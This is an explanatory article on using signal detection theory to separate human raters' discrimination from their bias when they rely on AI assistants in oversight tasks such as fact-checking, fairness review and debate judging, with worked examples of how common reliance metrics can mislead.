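# Separating discrimination from bias when measuring reliance on AI in oversight

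## Reliance on AI in rating, and the two quantities signal detection theory separates

Reliance on AI is the extent to which a person's judgement follows what an AI system recommends. How much reliance is right matters in AI oversight, the work of checking what AI systems produce, because the people checking often have an AI assistant of their own. Researchers commonly study reliance by comparing the ratings people give with the assistant's help to those they give without it. If the ratings differ, the assisted raters may be telling good outputs from bad ones more accurately, or they may only be readier to give one answer than the other. Researchers can measure each effect separately with signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence.

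### Rating with an assistant

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a realistic version of the task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users, and hired people through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate. Some raters did their own research online. Others could also consult an AI fact-checker, which split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers varied how much of this output raters saw. An assistant's *advice* is anything it shows that bears on the judgement. The simplest advice is a bare verdict, such as "inaccurate", and the rater must decide whether to follow it.

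For every sentence, the researchers also had a reference label from high-quality human raters, so they could count each rating as right or wrong. Measured against these labels, the AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. Someone who copied the AI's verdict on every sentence would therefore have been more accurate than the average unaided rater, but would have repeated the AI's mistakes on about 236 sentences.

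Jain and colleagues want to use such ratings as a signal for training, evaluating and monitoring models. When training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward it for outputs that people rate highly, so a rater who passes a false but plausible sentence helps reward the model for producing more of them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight still ultimately depends on human judgement, and that people are fast becoming its weak point as outputs grow longer and more complex.

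Researchers give two reasons for using AI to help oversee AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for systems that match or exceed highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, so they would use AI for part of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the more mundane reason that AI agents now carry out chains of actions too long for anyone to approve each one. It lists AI-assisted oversight alongside approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review.

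People who use an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong can make two kinds of mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting inaccurate advice and under-reliance as rejecting accurate advice. European law also addresses over-reliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page on the AI Act, overseers of a high-risk system must be able, among other things, to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

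Jain and colleagues define under-reliance and over-reliance slightly differently. A rater under-relies by giving the wrong label when the AI's verdict is right. Over-reliance is the extra error that appears when the verdict is wrong, beyond the errors unaided raters make on the same sentences. The unaided baseline matters because a rater who shares a mistake with the AI may well have arrived at it independently. But neither pair of definitions separates ability from inclination, because a rater who examines wrong advice closely and misses the flaw can make as many mistakes as one who follows it out of a general habit of agreeing.

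### Four outcomes and a threshold

Signal detection theory requires a yes-or-no question and a fact that settles it. In the sentence task, the *signal* is an inaccurate sentence, and "yes" means that the rater marks the sentence inaccurate. An analyst could instead make correct advice the signal and agreement the "yes", but that would measure something else. Each rating then falls into one of four cells.

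| | Rater marks it inaccurate ("yes") | Rater marks it accurate ("no") |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence is inaccurate (signal) | Hit | Miss |
| Sentence is accurate (no signal) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The last name can mislead here. In a correct rejection the rater rejects the idea that something is wrong, and so accepts the sentence.

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of inaccurate sentences that the rater marks inaccurate. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of accurate sentences that the rater marks inaccurate. Misses and correct rejections make up the remainder of each row, so H and F together contain all the information in the table. An analyst needs both, because a rater who marks every sentence inaccurate gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of inaccurate sentences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the similar example of someone who studies 25 faces,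 sees the same 25 again, and says that every one was on the list. That person could get a perfect score even with total amnesia.

In signal detection theory, raters who are not simply guessing still make errors because the evidence is noisy. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with the example of a person on a foggy street at night who hears what may be footsteps. Sounds, smells and faint outlines combine into a single impression, which is stronger on average when somebody is there but varies from one occasion to the next. A rater's impression that a sentence is wrong can vary in the same way. Some inaccurate sentences look fine, perhaps because the only error is a date that few people would question, and some accurate ones look suspicious.

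If we plot how often each strength of evidence occurs, the accurate and inaccurate sentences form two overlapping bell curves, with the inaccurate sentences further to the right. The rater sets a threshold and says "yes" to every sentence above it. Because the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Moving the threshold to the left catches more inaccurate sentences but also wrongly flags more accurate ones.

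Two distances describe this picture completely. The first, d′ ("d prime"), is the gap between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. It measures *discrimination*, how well the rater tells the two kinds of sentence apart. (Researchers often call this sensitivity, but in medicine that word means the hit rate.) The second, the *criterion* c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It measures how much evidence the rater requires before saying yes.

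The step from observed rates to distances uses the function z. For any proportion P, z(P) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share P of the area to its left. So z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1; in a spreadsheet the function is NORM.S.INV. Now centre the curve for accurate sentences at 0 and the curve for inaccurate ones at d′, give both a standard deviation of 1, and call the threshold k. False alarms are the part of the first curve to the right of k, which gives k = −z(F). Hits are the part of the second curve to the right of k, which gives d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two equations yields

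$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

and subtracting the midpoint, d′/2, from k yields

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A rater who cannot tell accurate from inaccurate sentences says yes equally often to both, so H equals F and d′ is zero. A c of zero is neutral, meaning that the rater misses inaccurate sentences at the same rate as they wrongly reject accurate ones. A rater with a negative c is inclined to say yes, and one with a positive c is reluctant to. A shift in c is a change in *bias*. Both formulas assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing d′ with a measure that lets the widths differ.

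If discrimination stays fixed while the threshold moves from one end of the axis to the other, H and F rise together from 0 to 1. Plotting H against F gives the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic"), which contains every pair of rates that one level of discrimination allows. Its equation is H = Φ(d′ + z(F)), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a point on the axis back into a proportion. When d′ is zero the curve is the diagonal, and as d′ grows it bows towards the top left corner, where the rater catches every signal and raises no false alarms. Discrimination determines which curve a rater is on, and the criterion determines the rater's position on that curve. Landy shows that the area under the curve is the probability of correctly identifying the signal in a pair of cases, one of each kind, by choosing the one with the stronger evidence.

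Signal detection theory took shape in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors there, and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied it to human perception. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* page traces the underlying idea to radar experts in the Second World War.

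### Two raters with the same discrimination

An exercise from WISE, a statistics-teaching site at Claremont Graduate University, has two observers, Anita and Bob. Anita has a hit rate of .90 and a false-alarm rate of .30, while Bob's rates are .68 and .09. On the sentence task, Anita would catch nine in ten inaccurate sentences and Bob about two in three. Someone who looked only at the missed flaws would conclude that Anita is much the better rater.

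For Anita, z(.90) is 1.282 and z(.30) is −0.524, so d′ is 1.806. For Bob, z(.68) is 0.468 and z(.09) is −1.341, so d′ is 1.809. The difference is a matter of rounding. Both of them sit on the same ROC curve, with an area of about .90 beneath it. What separates them is c, which is −0.38 for Anita and +0.44 for Bob. She marks a sentence inaccurate on fairly slight grounds, and he wants a good deal more before he does so. (WISE prints their criteria as .52 and 1.34. Those figures are k, the distance from the centre of the no-signal curve, and taking away half of d′ turns them into c. Landy uses the same convention, so a reader who compares criteria across publications has to check which of the two is meant.)

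Accuracy is a poor guide to a rater's discrimination and bias because it also depends on the *base rate*, the share of sentences that are inaccurate. If that share is p, the rater's accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

| | Anita | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .90 | .68 |
| False-alarm rate | .30 | .09 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| c | −0.38 | +0.44 |
| Accuracy if 20% of sentences are inaccurate | 74.0% | 86.4% |
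| Accuracy if 50% are inaccurate | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy if 80% are inaccurate | 86.0% | 72.6% |

If Anita and Bob each rate 1,000 sentences, 200 of which are inaccurate, Anita misses 20 of the inaccurate sentences and wrongly rejects 240 of the 800 accurate ones, making 260 errors. Bob misses 64 and wrongly rejects 72, making 136 errors. If 800 of the sentences are inaccurate instead, Anita's accuracy is more than 13 percentage points higher than Bob's, even though neither has become better or worse at recognising a false sentence.

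Accuracy can mislead even when a test has equal numbers of both kinds of sentence. On the two curves, Anita and Bob have nearly equal scores at 50% because their criteria happen to lie at similar distances on either side of neutral. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* compares one person with hit and false-alarm rates of .84 and .16 to another with rates of .98 and .50, on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, although both have a d′ of about 2.

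Now suppose that Anita and Bob are one person, before and after getting an AI assistant. The hit rate has dropped from .90 to .68, so an evaluator who counts missed flaws reports that the assistant does harm. On a set where 20% of the sentences are inaccurate, accuracy has risen by 12 points, so a second evaluator reports a clear benefit. Both results arise because the rater became less willing to call a sentence inaccurate, but no better at telling which ones are. Levi and colleagues open with a similar case from medicine, in which researchers find that patients score badly on a memory test and the patients are then treated for poor memory, although they may differ from other people only in how readily they call an item familiar.

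The distinction also affects how over-reliance is defined. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same two formulas to people who correct errors in AI-assisted work. It treats over-reliance as a problem only with the criterion, which is "too lenient for the stakes", and reflexive suspicion as the opposite fault. Lenient must mean lenient towards the text, which gives a *high* c because the signal is an error. This definition is narrower than the one Jain and colleagues use. If an assistant's fluent reasoning makes a false sentence harder to recognise, the rater's discrimination has fallen, and the resulting mistakes count as over-reliance on their definition but not on the narrower one. The difference matters in practice because instructions and incentives can move a rater's criterion, but a rater who cannot see the flaw needs better evidence.

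Real results often have this ambiguity. Shi and colleagues had committees of three raters judge, among other things, detailed plans for AI agents, some safe and some unsafe. Without help, the committees correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans. They correctly judged 81.2% with a list of candidate answers from an AI, and 84.9% with an assistant that broke the task into parts. Their accuracy on the safe plans rose.

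If unsafe plans are treated as the signal, the hit rate fell from .897 to .812 with the list of candidate answers, which lowers z(H) by about 0.38. Accuracy on safe plans improved, so the false-alarm rate fell too, and the change in discrimination depends on how far it fell. If unaided committees had, hypothetically, wrongly flagged 30% of the safe plans, a fall to about 18% would leave d′ unchanged. A smaller fall would mean that discrimination had got worse, and a larger one that it had improved, even though the committees let more unsafe plans through. The criterion rose in all three cases because both rates fell. A change in people's ratings with assistance therefore doesn't show whether their discrimination changed or only their criterion.

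## Choosing what the rater is supposed to detect

The values of d′ and c depend on what the analyst counts as the signal. Someone who checks a sentence with an AI fact-checker has to judge both whether the sentence is false and whether the fact-checker's verdict on it is correct. An analyst can therefore sort the same ratings into different tables, and may find an improvement in one and a loss in another.

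Suppose a rater reviews 2,000 outputs, half of them flawed. Working alone, the rater correctly judges 70% of the flawed outputs and 70% of the sound ones. An AI assistant gives a verdict on every output and correctly judges 85% of each kind, and its mistakes are independent of the rater's. The rater forms a view of each output, then sees the assistant's verdict and adopts it for a random half of the outputs. For the other half, the rater keeps the original view.

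### The output is flawed

At the *item level*, the signal is a flawed output, and "yes" means rejecting the output. The sentence task in the previous section worked this way. With the assistant's help, the rater's 2,000 ratings divide as follows.

| | Rater rejects the output ("yes") | Rater accepts the output ("no") |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed (1,000) | 775 hits | 225 misses |
| Output is sound (1,000) | 225 false alarms | 775 correct rejections |

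The rater is right about 85% of the outputs on which they copy the assistant and 70% of the rest, which averages 77.5%. That gives

$$d'_{\text{item}} = z(.775) - z(.225) = 0.755 + 0.755 = 1.51.$$

The rater alone has a d′ of z(.70) − z(.30) = 1.05. The assistant's d′ is z(.85) − z(.15) = 2.07. The criterion is zero in all three cases, so at the item level the assistant has simply improved the rater's discrimination.

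Item-level analysis measures how well the final ratings separate flawed outputs from sound ones. A flaw counts equally whether the assistant or the rater found it. A "yes" response can be a correction instead of a verdict. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, people correct AI-assisted work, and correcting an unsupported statement is a hit, while changing a true one is a false alarm. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies signal detection theory to a similar task in two online experiments, where participants validated information that an AI had extracted.

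### The advice is correct

At the *advice level*, the signal is correct advice, and "yes" means that the rater's final judgment agrees with the advice. The assistant was right about 1,700 of the 2,000 outputs, so the same ratings produce this table.

| | Rater ends up agreeing ("yes") | Rater ends up disagreeing ("no") |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct (1,700) | 1,445 hits | 255 misses |
| Advice is wrong (300) | 195 false alarms | 105 correct rejections |

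Where the rater copies the assistant, agreement is certain. Elsewhere the rater agrees with correct advice whenever their own view is right, which is 70% of the time, and with wrong advice whenever their own view is wrong, which is 30% of the time. So

$$H = .5(1) + .5(.70) = .85, \qquad F = .5(1) + .5(.30) = .65,$$

$$d'_{\text{advice}} = z(.85) - z(.65) = 1.036 - 0.385 = 0.65.$$

The criterion is −0.71, a strong readiness to agree.

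At the advice level, d′ measures how much the rater's agreement depends on whether the advice is right. This rater has a d′ of 0.65, even though they decided when to copy the assistant by tossing a coin. The score comes entirely from the outputs on which they ignored the assistant, so it is not evidence that they can tell good advice from bad.

Even a rater who has never seen the advice gets an advice-level score. Working alone, this rater gives the same answer as the assistant on 70% of the outputs where the assistant is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, for a d′ of 1.05. The two agree more often when the assistant is right because they judge the same outputs and both are right more often than not. The analyst can therefore conclude little from an advice-level d′ above zero without comparing it with the unaided baseline. Here, d′ falls by 0.40 from that baseline.

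The baseline matches the rater's item-level d′ in this example only because the errors are independent and equally common for flawed and sound outputs. In practice, people and assistants may well find the same outputs difficult. Suppose the rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the assistant is wrong. The rater must then be right 73.5% of the time when the assistant is right, and the unaided advice-level d′ is z(.735) − z(.50) = 0.63. Against that baseline, a score of 0.65 with assistance would mean no loss. An analyst needs to measure unaided accuracy on the items where the advice was wrong, because the two overall accuracies aren't enough to calculate the baseline.

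### The advice is correct, and the rater first disagreed

A narrower definition also takes correct advice as the signal, but counts only the cases where the rater's first answer differed from the AI's. "Yes" then means switching to the AI's answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance this way, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They argue that reliance has no meaning where the two recommendations match. Someone who already thought a sentence was false, and then reads that the AI agrees, would have given the same answer whether or not they relied on the AI.

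The invented rater initially disagrees with the assistant on 720 outputs. The assistant is right on 510 of these, and the rater is right on the other 210.

| | Rater switches ("yes") | Rater keeps the first answer ("no") |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct (510) | 255 hits | 255 misses |
| Advice is wrong (210) | 105 false alarms | 105 correct rejections |

Both rates are .50, so d′ is zero, as it should be for a coin toss. Defined this way, d′ measures whether people who have already made up their minds can tell when to change them. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start can't inflate the score, because the analyst has left them out. Berger and colleagues count hits and false alarms this way. Two common measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, are the rates of hits and correct rejections in this table.

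The narrower definition also has drawbacks. The analyst needs to know, or at least estimate, what each rater thought before seeing the advice. The table also leaves out 1,280 outputs on which rater and assistant agreed from the start, including 90 on which both were wrong. A study confined to disagreements would miss those 90 errors, which matter to anyone who wants to know what the rater and assistant both fail to catch.

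Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between willingness and discrimination, but measure it in payoffs. They compare a real decision-maker with an ideal one who sees the case and both recommendations and chooses between them as well as anyone could. They then restrict the ideal decision-maker to following the AI exactly as often as the real one does. The payoff lost through this restriction is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The remaining difference in payoff between the restricted ideal and the real decision-maker is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. A rater who tosses a coin has a discrimination loss whenever the cases contain any clue about which recommendation is better.

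### How the choice reverses the conclusion

The table below sets the coin-tossing rater beside the same person working alone, and beside someone who always adopts the assistant's answer.

| | Item-level d′ | Advice-level d′ | d′ on first disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 1.05 | 1.05 | No advice to switch to |
| Adopts the advice on a random half | 1.51 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Always adopts the advice | 2.07 | None (H = F = 1) | None (H = F = 1) |

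An evaluator would conclude from the item-level column that assistance improved discrimination and that more copying would improve it further, but from the advice-level column that assistance damaged discrimination and that more copying would destroy it. A rater who always agrees with the assistant has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the assistant at the item level, and therefore the same d′ of 2.07. At the advice level, that rater always says yes, so both rates are 1. d′ is undefined in that case because z(1) is infinite, but equal hit and false-alarm rates mean the rater isn't discriminating at all.

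Copying at random lowers advice-level d′, even though it looks like pure willingness to agree, which ought to affect only the criterion. This happens because random copying moves H and F in a straight line towards the corner of the graph where both equal 1, and the ROC curve bows above that line. A rater could also become readier to agree by demanding less evidence, giving way first on the outputs where their own impression was weakest. If they did this until they agreed with 65% of the wrong advice, they would agree with 92% of the correct advice, compared with 85% for the coin-tosser, and their d′ would still be 1.05. They would also be right about 84% of all outputs instead of 77.5%. A fall in advice-level d′ below the baseline is therefore a sign that the rater has become less selective about when to agree, since greater willingness to agree would not lower d′ by itself.

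Which level to use depends on what the evaluation is for. If the ratings will become training labels, the item level is the right one because it measures how many ratings are correct. A developer who was sure the assistant would stay at 85% might reasonably prefer the rater who always copies it, or use no rater at all.

If the person is there as a safeguard against the assistant's mistakes, the evaluator needs the advice level and its baseline. Of the 300 outputs the assistant gets wrong, the unaided rater judges 210 correctly, the coin-tosser 105 and the constant copier none. This matters most if the assistant gets worse. If its accuracy drops to 50%, perhaps because the outputs have changed in a way it handles badly, the constant copier is right 50% of the time, the coin-tosser 60% and the unaided rater 70%. An evaluator with only the earlier item-level scores would have ranked the three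 in the opposite order.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In *handover*, people take control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, they identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In *synergy*, they rely on the AI appropriately, to the point where person and AI together do better than either would alone. Measuring error detection directed at an assistant requires analysis at the advice level. Measuring synergy requires an item-level comparison with both the person alone and the AI alone. The coin-tosser does not achieve synergy, because a d′ of 1.51 is above the rater's own 1.05 but well below the assistant's 2.07.

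### Oversight as error detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) gives the fullest argument for treating oversight as a signal detection problem. Laws and ethical guidelines call for people to reduce the risks of AI systems, and Langer and colleagues argue that reliably detecting errors, including unfair as well as inaccurate outputs, is crucial to doing so. They think signal detection theory suits the problem because it measures discrimination and bias separately, and they suggest that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. Their argument is conceptual, and only experiments can settle whether a given explanation or warning affects d′ or c.

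In the oversight that Langer and colleagues discuss, the AI that produces the output is often also the adviser. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan for a radiologist to review. If the output under review is the tool's finding, a flawed output and wrong advice are the same thing. The item-level and advice-level tables then contain the same four counts in different cells, because catching an error means rejecting wrong advice. Writing H and F for the advice-level rates, the item-level hit rate is 1 − F and the false-alarm rate is 1 − H, and so

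$$d'_{\text{item}} = z(1-F) - z(1-H) = z(H) - z(F) = d'_{\text{advice}}.$$

Changing "yes" from accepting the AI's advice to reporting an error reverses the sign of the criterion, c, but not its size. Berger and colleagues credit Langer and colleagues with the idea of treating advice-taking as signal detection, but they define "yes" as accepting the advice, so a negative c describes someone who readily goes along with the AI. If "yes" means reporting an error, a negative c describes someone who readily objects to it. When a second AI advises people about the output of a first, as the fact-checker did in Jain and colleagues' study, accepting the advice is different from accepting the output.

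### When the flaw is unfairness

A reference label can settle whether a sentence is inaccurate, but there may be no way to settle whether a decision is unfair until somebody chooses a standard of fairness. Langer and colleagues make that choice part of the method.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, retell a hiring example from Langer and colleagues in which whether an overseer is right to flag a result depends on the fairness standard. The provider of a system that selects candidates for interview declares that each minority group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. The system invites four of ten male candidates and three of ten female candidates. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard, and an overseer who flags it scores a hit. But the employer that uses the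 system may judge the same result fair. With such small numbers, inviting one more woman would have made the two rates equal.

Fairness standards can also conflict. Suppose exactly four of the men and three of the women met the requirements for the job, and the system invited those seven. The result is still unfair by the provider's standard, but it is fair by a standard that equally qualified candidates should have equal chances. An overseer who lets the result through has missed a signal under the first standard and made a correct rejection under the second. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that the definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of violation.

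The law doesn't settle the matter either. According to *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, the 80% threshold is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and it is a crude test that flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an overseer in the European Union would have to apply EU non-discrimination law instead of the provider's statistic, and that this law has depended more on context and judicial intuition than on numbers. The provider, the employer and a court might therefore fill in the four cells differently for the same decisions.

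A low d′ is usually harder to interpret for judgements of unfairness than for judgements of accuracy. The overseer may be unable to detect unfairness, or may detect it well by a different standard from the analyst's. If the overseer always objects when qualified candidates have unequal chances, but the analyst scores the objections by selection rates, the overseer can appear to be guessing despite being consistent and attentive. One way to tell the difference is to score the same responses under each plausible standard. If d′ is high under one of them, the overseer can tell fair cases from unfair ones by that standard, and the dispute is about what fairness requires.

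The unit of analysis can also change. An overseer can't calculate a selection rate from a single application, and Gaube and colleagues observe that overseers who monitor fairness between groups often work with data gathered over days or weeks. Each batch of decisions is then one case, so a thousand hiring decisions reviewed in batches of fifty give an analyst only twenty cases from which to estimate both rates.

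### When the rater judges a debate

In AI safety, *debate* is a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone can recognise the better case. They can apply signal detection theory to debate by treating which side is right as the signal, but they have to label the sides carefully. If "yes" means choosing the correct side, every debate contains the signal. The hit rate is then the judge's accuracy, and there are no cases for calculating a false-alarm rate.

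The labels must instead come from something other than the truth. Suppose one AI, the critic, always argues that an output is flawed, and the other defends it. The signal is that the critic is right, and "yes" means siding with the critic, which brings back the item-level table. A judge who sides with the critic in 80% of the debates where the output is flawed, and in 40% of those where it is sound, has a d′ of 1.10 and a c of −0.29. This judge can tell good criticism from bad to some extent, and also leans towards the critic. (Textbooks have a separate convention for choosing between two alternatives presented side by side, which divides z(H) − z(F) by √2, so anyone comparing debate studies needs to know which version each one uses.)

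An analyst can measure bias only along the dimension that the labels describe. In debates where the speaking order is random, a judge might always side with whoever speaks first. If the verdicts are scored by critic and defender, this judge has hit and false-alarm rates of about .50, and so appears to have no discrimination and no bias. If the signal is instead that the first speaker is right, both rates are 1, which reveals the bias. Researchers who suspect that judges favour the first speaker, or the longer argument, can rescore the same verdicts by speaking order or argument length.

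The advice level has no direct counterpart in debate, because the judge receives two contradictory recommendations and one of them is always right. A debate study still needs an unaided baseline, with verdicts on the same questions from people who saw no debate, because judges who know the subject would get some answers right without hearing any arguments. An analyst can also treat each claim in a debate as a separate case, with a false claim as the signal. This gives many more cases per debate, though they aren't independent. It also measures a different skill, since a judge may spot most of the false claims and still pick the wrong winner because the one they missed decided the question.

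## Which reliance metrics change when only the willingness to follow advice changes

A rater can become readier to follow advice without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. Some reliance metrics then show an improvement and others a deterioration. To see how, imagine a rater whose advice-level d′ is always 1, working with an assistant whose advice is right in 80% of cases. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right one. Only the criterion moves, from +0.5, where the rater is reluctant to agree, to −1, where the rater agrees on slight grounds. At each criterion,

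$$H = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-d'/2 - c),$$

and those two rates determine everything else in the table.

| Metric | Formula | c = +0.5 | c = 0 | c = −0.5 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | F | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Under-reliance rate | 1 − H | 50% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Agreement, or switch fraction | .8H + .2F | 43% | 61% | 77% | 88% |
| Accuracy | .8H + .2(1 − F) | 57% | 69% | 77% | 81% |
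| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | H | 50% | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 1 − F | 84% | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| Average of RAIR and RSR | ½(H + 1 − F) | 67% | 69% | 67% | 62% |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | H − F | .34 | .38 | .34 | .24 |
| d′ | z(H) − z(F) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic is the same whether the cases are all the items in a study or only those on which the rater initially disagreed with the assistant. The switch fraction, RAIR and RSR use only the items with initial disagreement.

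Every row except the last changes. Between the first column and the last, accuracy rises by 24 percentage points and over-reliance more than quadruples. Even H − F, which looks like a simple measure of discrimination, falls from .38 to .24 as the rater approaches constant agreement. It would stay the same only if the ROC curve were a straight line parallel to the diagonal.

Researchers use most of these metrics. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments meant to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance, 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR. Under-reliance, agreement and the switch fraction were each reported in 8. At least five experiments therefore reported over-reliance without under-reliance.

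### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The *agreement fraction* is the share of cases in which the rater's final answer matches the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the rater changes to the AI's answer. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) traces both metrics to a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues. Neither metric depends on whether the advice was right, so neither measures discrimination. A rater who agreed with 88% of the advice at random would get the same score as the rater in the last column.

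Agreement also counts cases in which the AI changed nothing. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans. Their final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time, but they had switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, so nearly all the agreement existed before they saw its advice.

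The 3% figure is a share of all cases, and it comes to about 10% of first disagreements. Campagner and colleagues note that researchers also use the name "switch fraction" for the share of all cases, so readers who compare studies need to check the denominator.

*Weight of advice* does the same job for numerical judgements. It is the distance the rater moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice:

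$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial}|}.$$

A rater who first puts the chance that a sentence is false at 20%, learns that the AI puts it at 80%, and settles on 50% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Campagner and colleagues credit the measure to Harvey and Fischer (1997). For a yes-or-no judgement, the weight is 1 if the rater switches to the AI's answer and 0 if not, so its average over cases where the rater's first answer differs from the AI's is the switch fraction.

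All three metrics measure how much people follow advice. To learn anything about discrimination, an evaluator has to calculate them separately for good and bad advice. For example, a weight of advice of 0.6 when the AI is closer to the truth than the rater, and 0.2 when it is further away, would show that the rater was selective, which would not be visible from a single average of 0.4.

### Over-reliance alone, and accuracy split by whether the AI was right

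The over-reliance rate is the false-alarm rate at the advice level. It rises when discrimination falls, but also when the rater becomes more willing to follow advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) includes a table of five experiments on whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. One of these experiments measured only how often people relied on incorrect advice. It counts as evidence that explanations made reliance worse, but the same result would appear if explanations had made people follow all advice more often, including good advice.

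Two groups can also have the same over-reliance rate and very different discrimination, as two of the medical studies show. In one, 274 specialists and trainees assessed short endoscopy videos, and in the other, seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in 12 X-rays. Campagner and colleagues measure "automation bias" as the odds of giving up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, relative to the odds of keeping it. Its value is almost equal in the two studies, at 0.21 for endoscopy and 0.19 for X-rays, but the matching figure for keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right is 1.90 for endoscopy and 0.20 for X-rays.

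We can estimate the underlying rates from those figures and how often the clinicians switched. When clinicians first disagreed with the AI, they accepted wrong advice a little under a fifth of the time in both studies. They accepted correct advice about 35% of the time in the endoscopy study and about 80% in the X-ray study. This makes d′ roughly 0.5 in the endoscopy study and 1.8 in the X-ray study. The X-ray estimate rests on only 84 decisions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the over-reliance figures alone do not reveal a gap.

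Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right avoids this problem. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy is H when the AI is right and 1 − F when it is wrong, so the two figures together determine both d′ and c. According to Schemmer and colleagues, Wang and Yin used this split to test four kinds of explanation and found that only one, showing which features mattered most in the individual case, improved reliance. Jain and colleagues split their fact-checking results the same way.

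An analyst who looks at only one half of the split can easily misread it. For the imaginary rater, accuracy on correct advice rises from 50% to 93% while accuracy on wrong advice falls from 84% to 31%. If both accuracies rise, discrimination has improved, whatever happened to the criterion. If one rises and the other falls, the analyst has to calculate d′ to find out whether discrimination changed.

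Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people with AI advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the advice raised accuracy overall. That gain came mostly from the AI being right so often, so it is weak evidence that people knew when to follow the advice.

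Another metric, *failure detection*, divides the rate at which people reject wrong advice by the rate at which they reject correct advice. Campagner and colleagues attribute it to Merritt and co-authors (2015). It changes with willingness to follow advice, even though its name suggests discrimination and it equals 1 for anyone who rejects advice at random. For the imaginary rater, it rises from 1.7 to 4.6 across the table. By the last column, the rater rejects far fewer of the AI's failures, but the score is higher because rejections of correct advice have fallen by a larger proportion.

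### Accuracy and complementarity

Accuracy, the most common metric in Raees and Papangelis's review, can rise without any change in discrimination because following a good adviser more often is usually a good idea. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the formula for someone who cannot tell correct advice from wrong at all. If the AI's accuracy is p and the person agrees with a share A of its recommendations, then

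$$\text{expected accuracy} = (1 - p) + (2p - 1)A.$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time, raising this person's agreement with it from 50% to 90% raises their accuracy from 50% to 74%. In a study that reported only accuracy, the training or interface that produced this change could look very successful.

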